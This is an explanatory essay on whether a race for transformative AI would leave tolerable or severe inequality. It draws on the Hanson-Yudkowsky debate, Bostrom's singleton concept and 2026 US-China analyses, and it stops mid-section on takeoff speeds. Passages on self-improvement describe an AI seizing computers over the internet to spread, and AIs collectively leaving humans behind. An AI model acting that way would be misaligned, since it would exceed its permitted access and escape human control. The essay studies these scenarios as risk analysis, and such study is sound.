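# Whether a race to build transformative AI would leave tolerable or severe inequality, and how the winners might treat the losers

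## The question, its origin and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies and states have a motive to race for it because whoever builds it first may gain an advantage over everyone else. Economists and AI researchers have disagreed for years about how big that advantage would be. Some expect the winner to end up somewhat richer and stronger than the rest, while others think it could dictate terms to the whole world. They also disagree about whether a leader would trade with those behind it, share its gains with them, or take what they have.

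The more extreme forecast goes back to a 1965 article by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, and observed that designing machines is one of those activities. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage in which he concluded that such a machine could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any process in which AI improves AI, so that each gain speeds the next. Suppose a company's engineers need twelve months to build an AI tool that lets them work 1.5 times as fast. A second improvement of the same size and difficulty takes them eight months and a third a little over five. If this pattern continued, any number of improvements would fit inside three years. If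 each improvement is harder to find than the last, the process may slow down instead.

The best-known argument over how far ahead a winner would get took place in November 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute, a non-profit, later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The two had recently talked at a conference in Oxford, where Hanson proposed checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates, a test that had never occurred to Yudkowsky. On 12 November Hanson opened with a puzzle about UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to emerge with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade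 an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. Hanson wanted to see the analysis that led Yudkowsky to expect a single machine, programmed by hand, to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of that below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Yudkowsky wanted to know where Hanson's categories came from, and in particular why Hanson placed self-improving AI in the same class as farming and industry. They argued again in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to a summary on the forum LessWrong.

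### Two questions, four combinations

Within days, the debate ran into a confusion, still common, between being far ahead of others and being hostile to them. On 16 November Hanson listed factors that let the best competitor in a market pull far ahead, and one of his sentences implied that a competitor that dominates the rest is "unfriendly" for that reason alone. Yudkowsky objected that a mind could be stronger than every other and still harm nobody and give no orders. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. The confusion returned two weeks later, when Hanson wrote that "winner take all" amounts to total war where everything is at stake. In a total war, each side expects the other to seek complete victory, so all resources go to winning and no deal seems possible. Yudkowsky replied that he had spoken only of large jumps in capability, and that it was Hanson who had inferred war from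 them.

The topic involves two questions: how far the leader would be ahead of the others in capability, income or power, and how it would treat them. Answering the first does not settle the second, because the leader could treat the others well or badly whether its lead is large or small.

| | The leader respects or helps the losers | The leader fights or dispossesses the losers |
|---|---|---|
| **Modest gap** | Firms compete under ordinary property law; the slower ones lose market share and copy what they can | Two nearly equal states each expect the other to seek complete victory, and they ruin one another |
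| **Very large gap** | The leader could dictate terms, but it leaves others their property or gives them a share of the gains | The leader seizes resources, and nobody can stop it |

The upper right-hand cell is easy to overlook. A modest gap does not prevent a bitter war, and a war between near-equals may well last longer and destroy more than a quick defeat would. The lower left-hand cell also has defenders. Yudkowsky held that some possible minds, given the power to rule everyone, would not kill people, starve them or tell them how to live.

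The size of the inequality and the way winners treat losers can influence each other. A state that expects to be at a rival's mercy next year has a reason to attack this year, even if the rival would have behaved well. The expected gap then affects how the states treat each other before any gap exists. This causal link needs its own evidence, and it doesn't justify inferring how the leading state will behave from its strength.

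### Who races, who loses, and which gap to measure

A project is any company, state, or alliance of either that races to build transformative AI. A project can change hands during the race. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the 2008 exchange, expected that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would nationalise a private firm that held such a lead. A contest between companies might therefore become a contest between governments just as the lead begins to matter. The winning side could also be much smaller than a country. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described a single state, an elite group or even one individual gaining a decisive technological advantage, then harming the rest of humanity or appropriating enormous resources.

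The losers include rival projects that come second and countries that have no project but must live with the race's result. Citizens of the leading country may also lose if they neither own nor control the winning project. Yudkowsky's chief fear was that the winner might be the AI itself. He pointed out to Hanson that AIs could stay level with one another and still, as a group, leave all humans behind.

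The size of the gap therefore depends on who is compared with whom, as the industrial revolution illustrates. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) judged that Britain, where it started, did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. Western Europe as a whole gained a good deal more relative to outsiders. Hanson drew on this history to forecast only moderate inequality from AI. Even if he is right about projects that trade and share information with each other, a country outside that circle could fare much worse, so a forecast of moderate inequality needs to name the parties it covers.

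### Tolerable and severe gaps, and what a winner could do

A gap is tolerable if it leaves the losers their property and safety, and the means to bargain or catch up. Britain's head start over its Western European neighbours was of this kind. A gap is severe if it is large enough for the leader to dictate terms to the losers or take what they have. Hanson's example, which he thought very improbable, is an AI in a basement that within a few weeks grows powerful enough to take over the world.

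"Tolerable" and "severe" both describe what the leader is able to do. A severe gap is still severe if the leader is kind, because the losers' safety then depends on its goodwill. No single ratio separates the two. A country with half its rival's income can usually still defend itself, but one with half its rival's ability to find and destroy missiles may have reason to worry. Much also depends on what the losers already have. Yudkowsky conceded that existing nuclear missiles would deter an attacker armed only with crude nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom).

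A technology is winner-take-all if it gives whoever gets it first the option of dominating everyone else. This is essentially Yudkowsky's definition, and he illustrated it with a thought experiment about objects sent back in time. He guessed that someone who received a modern computer in 1950 could not conquer the world with it, because they would lack the chip factories that the computer industry depends on. A future nanofactory with a library of designs for generators and surveillance devices might be enough, since it could make its own supplies and copies of itself. Yudkowsky believed that AI belongs in the same category as the nanofactory. Hanson wanted to place technologies on a continuum instead, according to how far apart each one leaves the fortunes of those who compete over it. His measure is easier to apply to past cases, but it doesn't specify how large the gap must be before the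 winner has the option to dominate.

Bostrom says that a project with such an option has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology or force large enough for complete domination of its rivals. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, and that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The usual test case is the American monopoly on atomic bombs just after the Second World War. Readers of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argued over it in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it rebuilt its small stock of weapons. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recently lost much of its territory, army and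 industry to Germany and had recovered, and that American bombers would have had to get past a fairly good air force. Neither claim can be tested, but the objection is strong, because a country can have the only weapon of its kind and still be unable to impose its will.

A singleton is a world order with one decision-maker at the top. In Bostrom's account, the decision-maker can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify as well as a tyranny, and it could include many kinds of people with conflicting aims. Bostrom thought that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He counted avoiding extreme inequality among the possible benefits, because a singleton that people set up in advance might distribute the gains from a new technology more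 fairly than the winner of a race would. His main worry was that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation, because no neighbour would remain to overtake it, intervene or receive its refugees.

A project might therefore win a race for a winner-take-all technology and hold a decisive strategic advantage, but choose not to form a singleton. A singleton might also be created by treaty, without a race.

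### How a lead in time becomes a gap in capability

Reports about AI usually express a project's lead in months. Whether a few months matter depends on how fast capability is growing. Suppose that a project's capability doubles every D months, and that a follower travels the same path L months later. After t months the leader has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D) and the follower by a factor of 2^((t − L)/D). Dividing the one by the other gives the gap:

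gap = 2^(L/D)

The elapsed time t drops out, so with a constant lead and a constant doubling time, the ratio between the two projects stays the same throughout the race, although the absolute gap between them widens. The ratio depends on the number of doublings that fit into the lead. A lead of four months works out as follows.

| Doubling time | Doublings in four months | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
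|---|---|---|
| 12 months | one third | 1.26-fold |
| 4 months | 1 | 2-fold |
| 1 month | 4 | 16-fold |

The last row is not an arbitrary choice. Hanson expected the next great change in the growth of the world economy to bring a doubling time of between a week and a month. At one week, four months would hold about seventeen doublings, and the gap would exceed 100,000-fold. (Economic output and AI capability are different quantities and need not double at the same rate, so this only illustrates the scale.)

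By the same formula, the gap in capability depends heavily on which parties are compared. If capability doubles every four months, a rival four months behind the leader has half the leader's capability. A country that has no project of its own and gets each new system two years late has one sixty-fourth of it.

All of this assumes that the follower makes the same progress as the leader at the same pace, only later. Followers often do better, because they can copy, hire away staff or buy the product. They do worse if the leader cuts off their supplies or buys up the scarce inputs. An intelligence explosion also complicates the calculation, because the doubling time shrinks. In the example of the engineers, each improvement to their tools makes them 1.5 times as fast. A follower four months behind lacks one improvement in month 14, so the leader is 1.5 times as capable. By month 35 the follower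 is still four months behind but lacks four improvements, and the leader is about 5 times as capable.

The ratio also measures only capability. Yudkowsky noted that a lead in making self-replicating machines is not yet a lead in weapons, because somebody must still design, build and use the weapons. A project with a brief lead might therefore run out of time before it could turn capability into force.

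The formula does not determine whether a lead stays four months long as growth accelerates. If rivals also find similar innovations faster, the lead may shrink in proportion to the doubling time. A lead that always equals a third of a doubling time yields a 1.26-fold gap whether it lasts four months or ten days. Hanson considered this kind of proportional lead when he argued that early adopters gain less with each new mode of growth.

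## The case that the gap stays moderate

Hanson's forecast of moderate inequality starts from earlier occasions when growth sped up. According to his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, the human population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million during roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, doubling about every 250,000 years. The farming population then doubled about every 900 years, and world output now doubles about every 15 years. Each new mode of growth was between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before it. Hanson expects another jump of that size to cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

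### Each transition gave its first movers less

In *History of Transition Inequality*, a blog post from June 2008, Hanson asked how much the first groups to adopt each new mode had gained relative to everyone else. Among early humans, the winners took nearly everything. Our ancestors passed through a few bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand people gave rise to everyone now alive, and later waves of explorers from Africa seem to have almost completely displaced earlier ones. Farmers displaced far fewer people, contributing only about 20 to 50% of the later population in the parts of Europe, Africa and Bali they invaded, because the locals learned to farm fast enough to survive. Industry seems to have changed ancestry even less. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of the people alive today descend from those Europeans.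 He estimated that their share of descendants grew less than 2.5-fold, though he granted that they had gained more in GDP.

A day later, in *Outside View of Singularity*, he offered three reasons for the decline. One is that later head starts spanned fewer generations. If the first movers stay ahead for a third of a doubling time before others find similar innovations, and a human generation lasts 25 years, the first hunters would have had more than 3,000 generations to outbreed everyone else. The first farmers would have had 12, and the first industrialists less than one.

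Hanson warned that this reason is sensitive to changes in generation times, and AI could change them drastically. If a program takes an hour to copy and the economy doubles every month, a third of a doubling time contains about 240 generations. That would put AI somewhere between the hunters and the farmers. (Copies also need computers to run on, and nobody can build those in an hour.)

Hanson had more confidence in his other two reasons, information sharing and trade. When groups cannot share information, an innovation spreads only as the people who have it displace others. A better brain has to spread this way, whereas neighbours can easily copy a method of planting grain. Trade also makes it harder for competitors to displace one another, because it makes them interdependent. Hanson used this reasoning to explain why Britain gained only a little on the rest of Western Europe, since the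 whole region industrialised as a unit. He expected small groups to find it increasingly hard to pull ahead as trade tied larger regions together.

The evidence for this argument is thin. Three transitions give only two steps in a trend, and Hanson measured them mainly by ancestry. A reader of the first post objected that the important inequality is in power. The size of the gap also depends on how one measures it. If Western Europeans went from 18% of humanity to the ancestors of half of it, their ratio to everyone else rose about 4.6-fold, from 18:82 to 50:50. That is far less than the near-total displacement of the hunting era, so the trend does point the way Hanson says. But "moderate" understates the gap at the industrial revolution, especially if one counts income as well as descendants.

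### What makes competitors' results vary

In November 2008, Hanson imagined several firms designing the next lawn mower or mobile phone, and asked how much better the best design would be than the second best, the average or the worst. His post "Friendliness Factors", included in his book with Yudkowsky, lists fifteen factors that affect the answer.

| Factor | How it works | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
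| Resource variance | Competitors start with unequal resources | Widens |
| Cumulative advantage | Earlier wins make later wins easier | Widens |
| Grab it first | A valuable resource is cheap to seize and defend | Widens |
| Competitor effort | Competitors work longer, or spend more, before anyone compares results | Widens |
| Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Widens |
| Legal barriers | Laws stop competitors from sharing inputs, standards or information | Widens |
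| Interdependence | Firms buy inputs from each other, so suppliers gain when the winner does | Narrows |
| Information leaks | Others copy the best | Narrows |
| Shared standards | Common designs make leaked information easier to use | Narrows |
| Anti-trust | Society stops a few from winning too much | Narrows |
| Niche density | Each competitor can survive in a niche of its own | Narrows |
| Competitor count | With more rivals, the best is less far ahead of the second best but further ahead of the average | Either |
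| Quality sensitivity | Demand may depend a lot or very little on quality | Either |
| Network effects | Users want the product that others use, whatever its quality | Widens sales, with or without better quality |
| Sharing deals | Firms that own parts of each other share more information but also tolerate more inequality | Either |

Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors Hanson had listed by then and suggested more, many of which Hanson added. Competitors with very different designs will differ more in their results. A project gains if its output quickly becomes an input to its next improvement, which Yudkowsky called recursivity. Some resources are also exclusive. For example, an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can then defend them against other AIs. Yudkowsky expected less inequality among competitors that share values, keep binding agreements to divide the proceeds, or don't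 want to be on top. He focused mostly on recursivity, differences in design and cumulative advantage. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

The items on the list have no weights, so nobody can add them up to get a forecast. But the list helps organize what people know about AI developers today.

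Information leaks in large amounts. Colin Kahl, a Stanford political scientist who was the Pentagon's third-ranking civilian under President Biden, described the main channels in a 2026 lecture. Chinese companies collect the answers of American models on an enormous scale and use them to train their own, a practice called distillation. They also obtain smuggled chips and rent computers in other countries. Kahl thinks these channels, along with efficient methods the Chinese companies have found themselves, explain how they stay within months of the American leaders with far less computing power. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls it almost impossible to keep knowledge in this field from spreading, and he expects Americans to copy Chinese discoveries too.

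Shared designs make copying easier. Alibaba, a Chinese company, lets anyone download its Qwen models. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* reports more than 700 million downloads and over 180,000 models that others have built from Qwen. A latecomer who starts from such a model skips much of the work the first developer had to do.

The effect of dependence on suppliers is less clear. Kahl says one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. By Hanson's reasoning, this should narrow the gap, since TSMC prospers along with whichever customer wins. But the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. Those restrictions are a legal barrier in Hanson's sense and widen the gap between the two countries, although smuggling and foreign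 data centres weaken them.

American firms control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%, according to Kahl's article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). If advantages in AI are cumulative, this seven-fold difference in a key input is worrying. But network effects look weak. Furman points out that people had to join Facebook because their friends were on it, while someone can use Claude even if everyone else uses ChatGPT, and can switch fairly easily.

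The winnings could also spread if the losers own part of the winner. Furman gives ownership as one reason the location of the leading companies matters, because their owners collect the millions or billions. Those gains are a source of inequality for anyone without shares.

### Why Engelbart's team took over nothing

Hanson's test case for a small team with a big head start was Douglas Engelbart, the American computer pioneer who invented the mouse. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would rapidly improve one another, and he then led a skilled team that worked on the plan for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. He never suggested that his group might take over the world, but he came closer than anyone else Hanson knew of to carrying out the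 plan of UberTool, the imaginary company with self-improving tools. He also understood the most powerful invention of the century long before most people did. His team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. In IEEE Spectrum he argued that most improvements across whole economies also come from hands-on builders and users, and that no single technology visibly accelerated world output between 1950 and 2003. A project that keeps its tools secret loses the help of those users.

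Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outpaced the rest of the world, but for a different reason. He thought Engelbart's tools sped up the visible part of intellectual work, such as cutting and pasting text, but not the hard thinking. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. A better word processor also does little to help anyone invent the next one.

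Engelbart's team also got most of its technology from outside, as any small company does. Suppose that a project produces a share *s* of the progress it uses, and that its private tools raise its own productivity by a fraction *b*. Its overall progress then speeds up by roughly:

speed-up = s × b

In Yudkowsky's example, a project creates 1% of the progress it uses and becomes 50% more productive. That progress speeds up by half a percent, too little for anyone to notice. If the project created half of the progress it used, the speed-up would be 25%.

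Hanson and Yudkowsky could both accept this arithmetic, and their disagreement about AI is largely over *s*. Hanson's case requires *s* to stay small for any single project. Yudkowsky thought that a tool that was itself a mind could raise *s* by taking over more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders now do. Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a small team with clever tools still depends on everyone else, but it is much weaker evidence about tools that can do everyone else's work.

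### The cost of self-sufficiency

Hanson (1999) had argued for a small *s* well before the debate, in *Dreams of Autarky*. He said that futurists, including himself, expected too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. Until a few centuries ago, a small tribe could make nearly everything it needed. Then towns specialised, followed by regions and countries. Specialists who work close together get so much better at their specialty that the savings far outweigh the cost of shipping goods around the world. Hanson suspected that people still have the tribe in mind when they imagine space colonies, household factories that can make anything, or one AI project that outgrows the world.

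The household factory illustrates the mistake. Manufacturing made up about 15% of GDP when Hanson wrote, and its physical equipment about 5%. Control over individual atoms would by itself make only the equipment cheap. To make all of manufacturing cheap, the factory would also need to run its own quality control, waste management and repairs, which would take far better AI than anyone had.

Hanson argued that one AI project could outgrow everyone else only if progress in its field depended only on advances in that field, a small group could keep producing those advances at will, and success in the field was enough to take over everything else. He knew of no technology that met these conditions. Designing smaller chips, for example, keeps getting harder, and designers keep making progress because a richer world can spend more on the problem.

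When Hanson returned to the argument in 2008, Yudkowsky answered that although sending information costs almost nothing, a typical computer did its hard calculations on its own processors instead of sending them to distant specialists. That was a fair observation at the time, but AI has since moved towards remote computing. As Kahl describes, someone who asks a chatbot a question sends it elsewhere to be answered with large amounts of computing power, and the companies that own the biggest data centres do much of that work.

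Hanson conceded that autarky is possible and that the real question is whether people will think it worth what they would give up. This weakens his argument, because governments may well think so if they fear that a rival could cut them off. Kahl thinks American export controls have made China somewhat keener to build its own chips, and Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* also describes an incentive for Chinese policymakers to pursue a fully self-reliant supply chain.

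The other problem is that Hanson himself expected very fast growth to discourage slow long-distance transport and encourage local production. If the economy doubles every week or every month, a component that spends a month at sea arrives one to four doublings late. Growth that fast could weaken the interdependence that he expected to hold a leader back, though it would not stop information from travelling.

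### Two leaders with different strengths

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs), Kahl argues that the contest between the United States and China has no single finish line. The two countries compete to build the best models, control computing infrastructure, get the rest of the world to adopt their technology, and put AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one of these areas does not automatically carry over to another. Kahl writes that the most plausible outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in some areas. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre distinguish at least five races and warn that reaching the frontier first is not enough to win.

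The evidence that the United States and China have different strengths is fairly good. American companies have the best models and most of the computing power, but Kahl thinks the best American and Chinese models already differ only marginally on routine jobs such as summarising documents or answering customers. China dominates the market for commercial drones, and in recent years it has installed more industrial robots than all other countries combined. Kahl thinks the Trump administration made a divided outcome more likely in December 2025, when it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip.

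Hanson expects the gap to stay moderate because followers will copy and trade their way back towards the leader, while Kahl expects rivals to occupy different niches. Kahl's argument requires the niches to stay separate, and an AI good enough to design better robots and chips might carry its owner's lead from one niche to the next. Kahl allowed for something like this in his lecture, saying that if AI came to improve itself without human help, and if this took a great deal of computing power, the first mover might gain a profound advantage past some threshold. His forecast of bipolarity therefore applies to a world in which AI development has not crossed that threshold.

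A related view, held by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, among others, is that spreading a technology through an economy matters more than inventing it. Furman compares AI companies' progress to raising a car's top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour, which matters to racing drivers, though 100 is plenty for almost everyone else. He expects AI's effect on the whole economy to depend much more on how people use it in their jobs than on which country reached the frontier first. Wang, a writer quoted by the Lowy Institute, says he is sceptical about decisive strategic advantage but not about AI. He advises the United States to build more power stations, revive manufacturing and help companies use AI.

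Furman sees large effects on demand from building data centres but no large effects on productivity so far, so there is little evidence yet on whether early inventors or early adopters gain more. He also makes an exception for cybersecurity, espionage and military uses, where a system's value depends on how it compares with the rival's and the second best "just may not work". This exception matters because an advantage in force may make a gap severe sooner than an advantage in productivity would. The adoption argument is therefore a decent reason to expect moderate gaps in income, but a much weaker reason to expect moderate gaps in power.

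### Industrial Europe and everyone else

In the Industrial Revolution, Hanson's favourite example, no mill owner used steam power to take over the world and Britain did not leave its neighbours far behind, but Europe as a whole came to dominate other continents. The example therefore suggests a moderate gap if an AI project turns out to be more like a firm or a country, and a severe one if it is more like a continent.

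His best reply is that more countries can now advance together. If Western Europe industrialized as a group because information and trade moved easily within it, the next transition could include most of the world and leave few outsiders to fall behind. Downloadable models give this some support. The Cipher Brief reports that governments across the Global South, the poorer countries outside the main industrial powers, are coming to rely on Chinese open models for their own AI efforts.

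Being able to use a model does not mean a country can build the next one. Kahl thinks that only the United States and China have the combination of data, computing power, infrastructure and energy that frontier models require, although other countries may find a role. Furman calls Europe's best model "OK" but not a contender. Vashistha (2026) writes in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed. If the leaders stopped releasing their models, most countries could keep the old ones but would have trouble replacing them. The evidence for a moderate gap is therefore mostly about the United States, China and their companies.

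Hanson's forecast of moderate inequality between projects is compatible with enormous inequality between owners and workers within a country. In IEEE Spectrum, he expected human labour to earn only a minor share of income once machines could do most mental work. Wages might even fall too low for most people to live on, while the wealth of those who own land or machine businesses grew about as fast as the economy. If wealth doubled every month and wages stood still, an owner's wealth would grow more than 4,000-fold relative to a worker's wages in a year. Hanson thought even a small part of the new wealth would be enough for humans to live comfortably, but people without property would have to get their share from someone else.

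### Code on a server

A reader raised another objection in a 2008 comment on Hanson's post, arguing that rivals could usually reverse-engineer a new farming or industrial technique, whereas an AI developer can keep its code on its own server and sell only the use of it. Tamper-proof hardware might protect even the code inside robots. If so, Hanson's trend towards easier sharing of information could reverse just when it matters most.

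Distillation is the best argument so far that the gap will stay moderate. Chinese developers can learn from American models without their code by training on the models' answers, which companies have to provide if they want customers. American companies forbid this in their terms of service but have not managed to stop it. Furman accepts that a developer might protect "a small edge".

The answer works less well against a developer that withholds its best system, because rivals cannot distil outputs they never see. Kahl recounts how Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that could find software flaws people had missed for decades, while banks and operators of critical infrastructure strengthened their defences. Whether rivals can catch up by other means also affects strategy. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the United States should concentrate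 on getting its systems into use abroad if catching up is easy, and put more effort into guarding the inputs and know-how behind its lead if catching up is hard.

Secrecy costs money, though. A company that sells nothing gives up the revenue that would pay for its next round of chips, along with the users whose small discoveries Hanson thought so important. Investors have put enormous sums into AI companies expecting a profit, and they may not wait long for a return from one that hides its product. A government could pay for the chips out of taxes, so secrecy is a stronger objection in a race between states than in a race between companies.

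## The case that one project pulls far ahead

A developer loses less by working in secret if it doesn't depend on outsiders for what it needs. In "Total Nano Domination", a post from his 2008 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky tried to work out when a developer might become that self-sufficient. He granted that this had not happened with computers. Engineers use computers to design better ones, but no country has turned an early advantage in computing into control of the world. Anyone who writes better software still has to buy chips and electricity from others.

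Machines that build things atom by atom might remove this dependence, because they could make their own parts and power supplies. Even then, Yudkowsky thought it plausible that nobody would gain a sudden advantage. Countries would have machines that made 25%, then 90%, then 99% of their own parts, so no country would suddenly become the only one with machines that could copy themselves. He also expected design and debugging to stay slow after manufacturing became easy. He worried more about a race in which machines also did the research.

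### What a lead of one day could be worth

Yudkowsky imagined that countries already had such machines and were racing to create uploads, which are computer simulations of particular human brains that can do the work of the originals. One country succeeds a day before the others, whose uploads still have seizures and memory faults. The leading country's uploads run at 10,000 times human speed, so in the first hour they have more than a year to think. They use it to repair their faults and reach 100,000 times human speed. In the second hour they have another eleven years. By then they run a million times as fast as people and can start making themselves more intelligent.

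A short formula gives the value of such a lead:

thinking time in years = (speed relative to humans × lead in days) / 365

A one-day lead gives uploads running at 100,000 times human speed about 274 years of subjective time. If they run at a million times human speed for the last 22 hours of that day, they get about 2,500 years.

Yudkowsky's example depends on a hardware overhang, in which a large stock of fast computers exists before anyone has the software to make full use of them. He accepted that if uploads arrived while computers were still slow, the first ones might run at a hundredth of human speed, so a day's lead would give them 14 minutes of thought. The example also counts thinking time as progress, but chemical reactions and clinical trials take as long for an upload as for anyone else.

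Hanson asked whether the scenario assumed that the leading team would make everything it needed on site, so efficiently that its output doubled in much less than a day and it soon had more uploads than all its rivals together. Yudkowsky replied that the scenario did not depend on manufacturing, since a cubic metre of the advanced computers and a megawatt of electricity would run plenty of uploads.

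That is a good answer for software, because a team that already has its computers can improve its programs for a day without any deliveries. But if the team invents a better chip or weapon, someone has to make it, and in most imaginable worlds that would be a supplier who must first rebuild a factory. The story avoids this delay only because its countries already own machines that can make almost anything on the spot. Hanson was therefore right that self-sufficiency is built into the example, at least when inventions have to be manufactured.

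Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with batteries. When a laboratory today reports one that is 50% better, little happens for years, because somebody has to build a factory first. If every army could rebuild its equipment immediately, a defence minister might have five minutes before a rival's weapons contained the new battery. Yudkowsky didn't expect the upload race to happen, because he thought somebody with computers that powerful would build a dangerous AI by brute force first. He used the upload race to argue that races become less stable as each project does more of its own work, even if all the projects start out equal.

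### When sharing prevents domination and when it doesn't

Two days later, in the comments on Hanson's post "Total Tech Wars", Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technological landscape. They differ in how steeply one advance leads to the next, and therefore in how much it helps competitors to share their findings.

| Landscape | If projects keep discoveries to themselves | If projects share them |
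|---|---|---|
| **Smooth** | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| **Somewhat steep** | One project's gains compound until it dominates the rest | The leader produces only a small part of all progress and cannot dominate |
| **With cliffs** | One project dominates | One project may still make a discovery that gives it the option of taking over |

Sharing can fail in a landscape with cliffs even if every project has shared honestly until then. One project might make the crucial discovery the day after the last exchange. It might also leave the agreement and combine its own secret discoveries with what the others still publish. Yudkowsky placed atom-by-atom manufacturing in the somewhat steep landscape, where expectations can decide the outcome. If everyone there expects the others to hoard discoveries, everyone hoards and one project wins. He placed AI in the landscape with cliffs, where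 he thought preventing a single winner would take special effort.

Hanson answered that people can treat any technology as winner-take-all just because they expect others to, so this is no reason to single out AI. He said Yudkowsky needed "a damn good additional argument" to claim that AI was far more winner-take-all than anything humans had ever invented. He also wrote that governments have wasted a great deal of money trying to win technological races, and that they tend to overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of letting others lead.

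This was a fair demand. The three landscapes are a useful way to sort technologies, but they don't show where AI belongs.

### Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a cliff

Yudkowsky's most important reason is self-improvement. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. If *k* is below 1, the chain dies out after a total of 1 / (1 − *k*) improvements, which is ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, the chain continues until something else stops it. He compared this to a pile of uranium, which can go from harmless to explosive when somebody adds more uranium. He also noted that an accident can make a sphere of plutonium "prompt critical", meaning the neutrons released at the instant of fission are enough to sustain the chain reaction. Its neutron output can then double in a tenth of a second, even if *k* is only 1.0006.

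More computers might have the same effect on an AI that was already improving itself slowly. Yudkowsky thought it might rent them or break into them over the internet. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times better at improving itself, that could push *k* above 1. He thought a successful AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas the brains of our ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold.

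This argument also depends on spare hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes the kind of takeoff Yudkowsky had in mind, in which China is six months ahead of the United States one night and has fusion power and starships the next morning. The essay casts doubt on this scenario because computing power often limits AI today. A developer that already uses every chip it can afford has no 5,000-fold reserve for its AI to expand into.

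In 2008, Yudkowsky considered an AI that already used huge amounts of hardware and that its programmers improved more or less smoothly to the level of an average human. He thought this less likely than a sudden jump, and said it would count against his view to some degree if it happened. AI has developed in roughly this way for most of the time since. He also predicted that such a system could not keep improving smoothly to well above human level without coming to understand its own workings and taking off, and progress up to human level does not test that prediction.

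His second reason was that AI depends more on insight. If progress comes from a few deep ideas, whoever has one first gains a lot at once, whereas thousands of small improvements are likely to come from many places. He expected a jump once an AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. He also didn't think rivals could make up for a worse mind by having more of them, since four chimpanzees together can't match one human, even though a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

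Later developments have most weakened the third reason, barriers to trade between AIs. Two AIs that see the same apple will form their own internal concepts of it, and these are hard to share, especially if the AIs' designs differ. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that people who wrote a new AI program might obtain raw data from others, but never anything another program had already learned. He concluded that an AI's improvements to itself would mostly stay within that AI. Different systems' internal concepts may still be as incompatible as he described, but developers can now get around that with downloadable models and distillation.

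Even if all AIs traded improvements freely, nobody could install them in a human brain. Yudkowsky compared humans in such an economy to a country that no one can invest in and cannot adopt new technology.

Hanson distrusted the whole method, arguing that it is easy to invent a theory about a distant and unusual event, so a new concept should first prove useful on familiar cases, where data are plentiful. Yudkowsky asked which concepts, tested before humans existed, would have predicted what humans did. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction.

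Past data can also support more than one forecast. The number of transistors on a chip has grown steadily for decades, and this growth can be read as a function of time, of money invested, or of the effort of researchers who think at a constant human speed. All three readings fit the record, and their forecasts differ only when the researchers themselves run on the new chips, which had never happened. Yudkowsky had good reason to say that history left the question open, but the same lack of evidence meant he could not show that a sudden takeoff would occur. He said himself that no mathematics could predict the course of such a takeoff in numbers.

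### Bostrom's comparison of the lead with the takeoff

Bostrom made the argument less dependent on any one story. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked how long it would take to get from machines of about human ability to machines far beyond it, and how that compares with the leading project's head start. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* sets out his categories. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The speed depends on a ratio:

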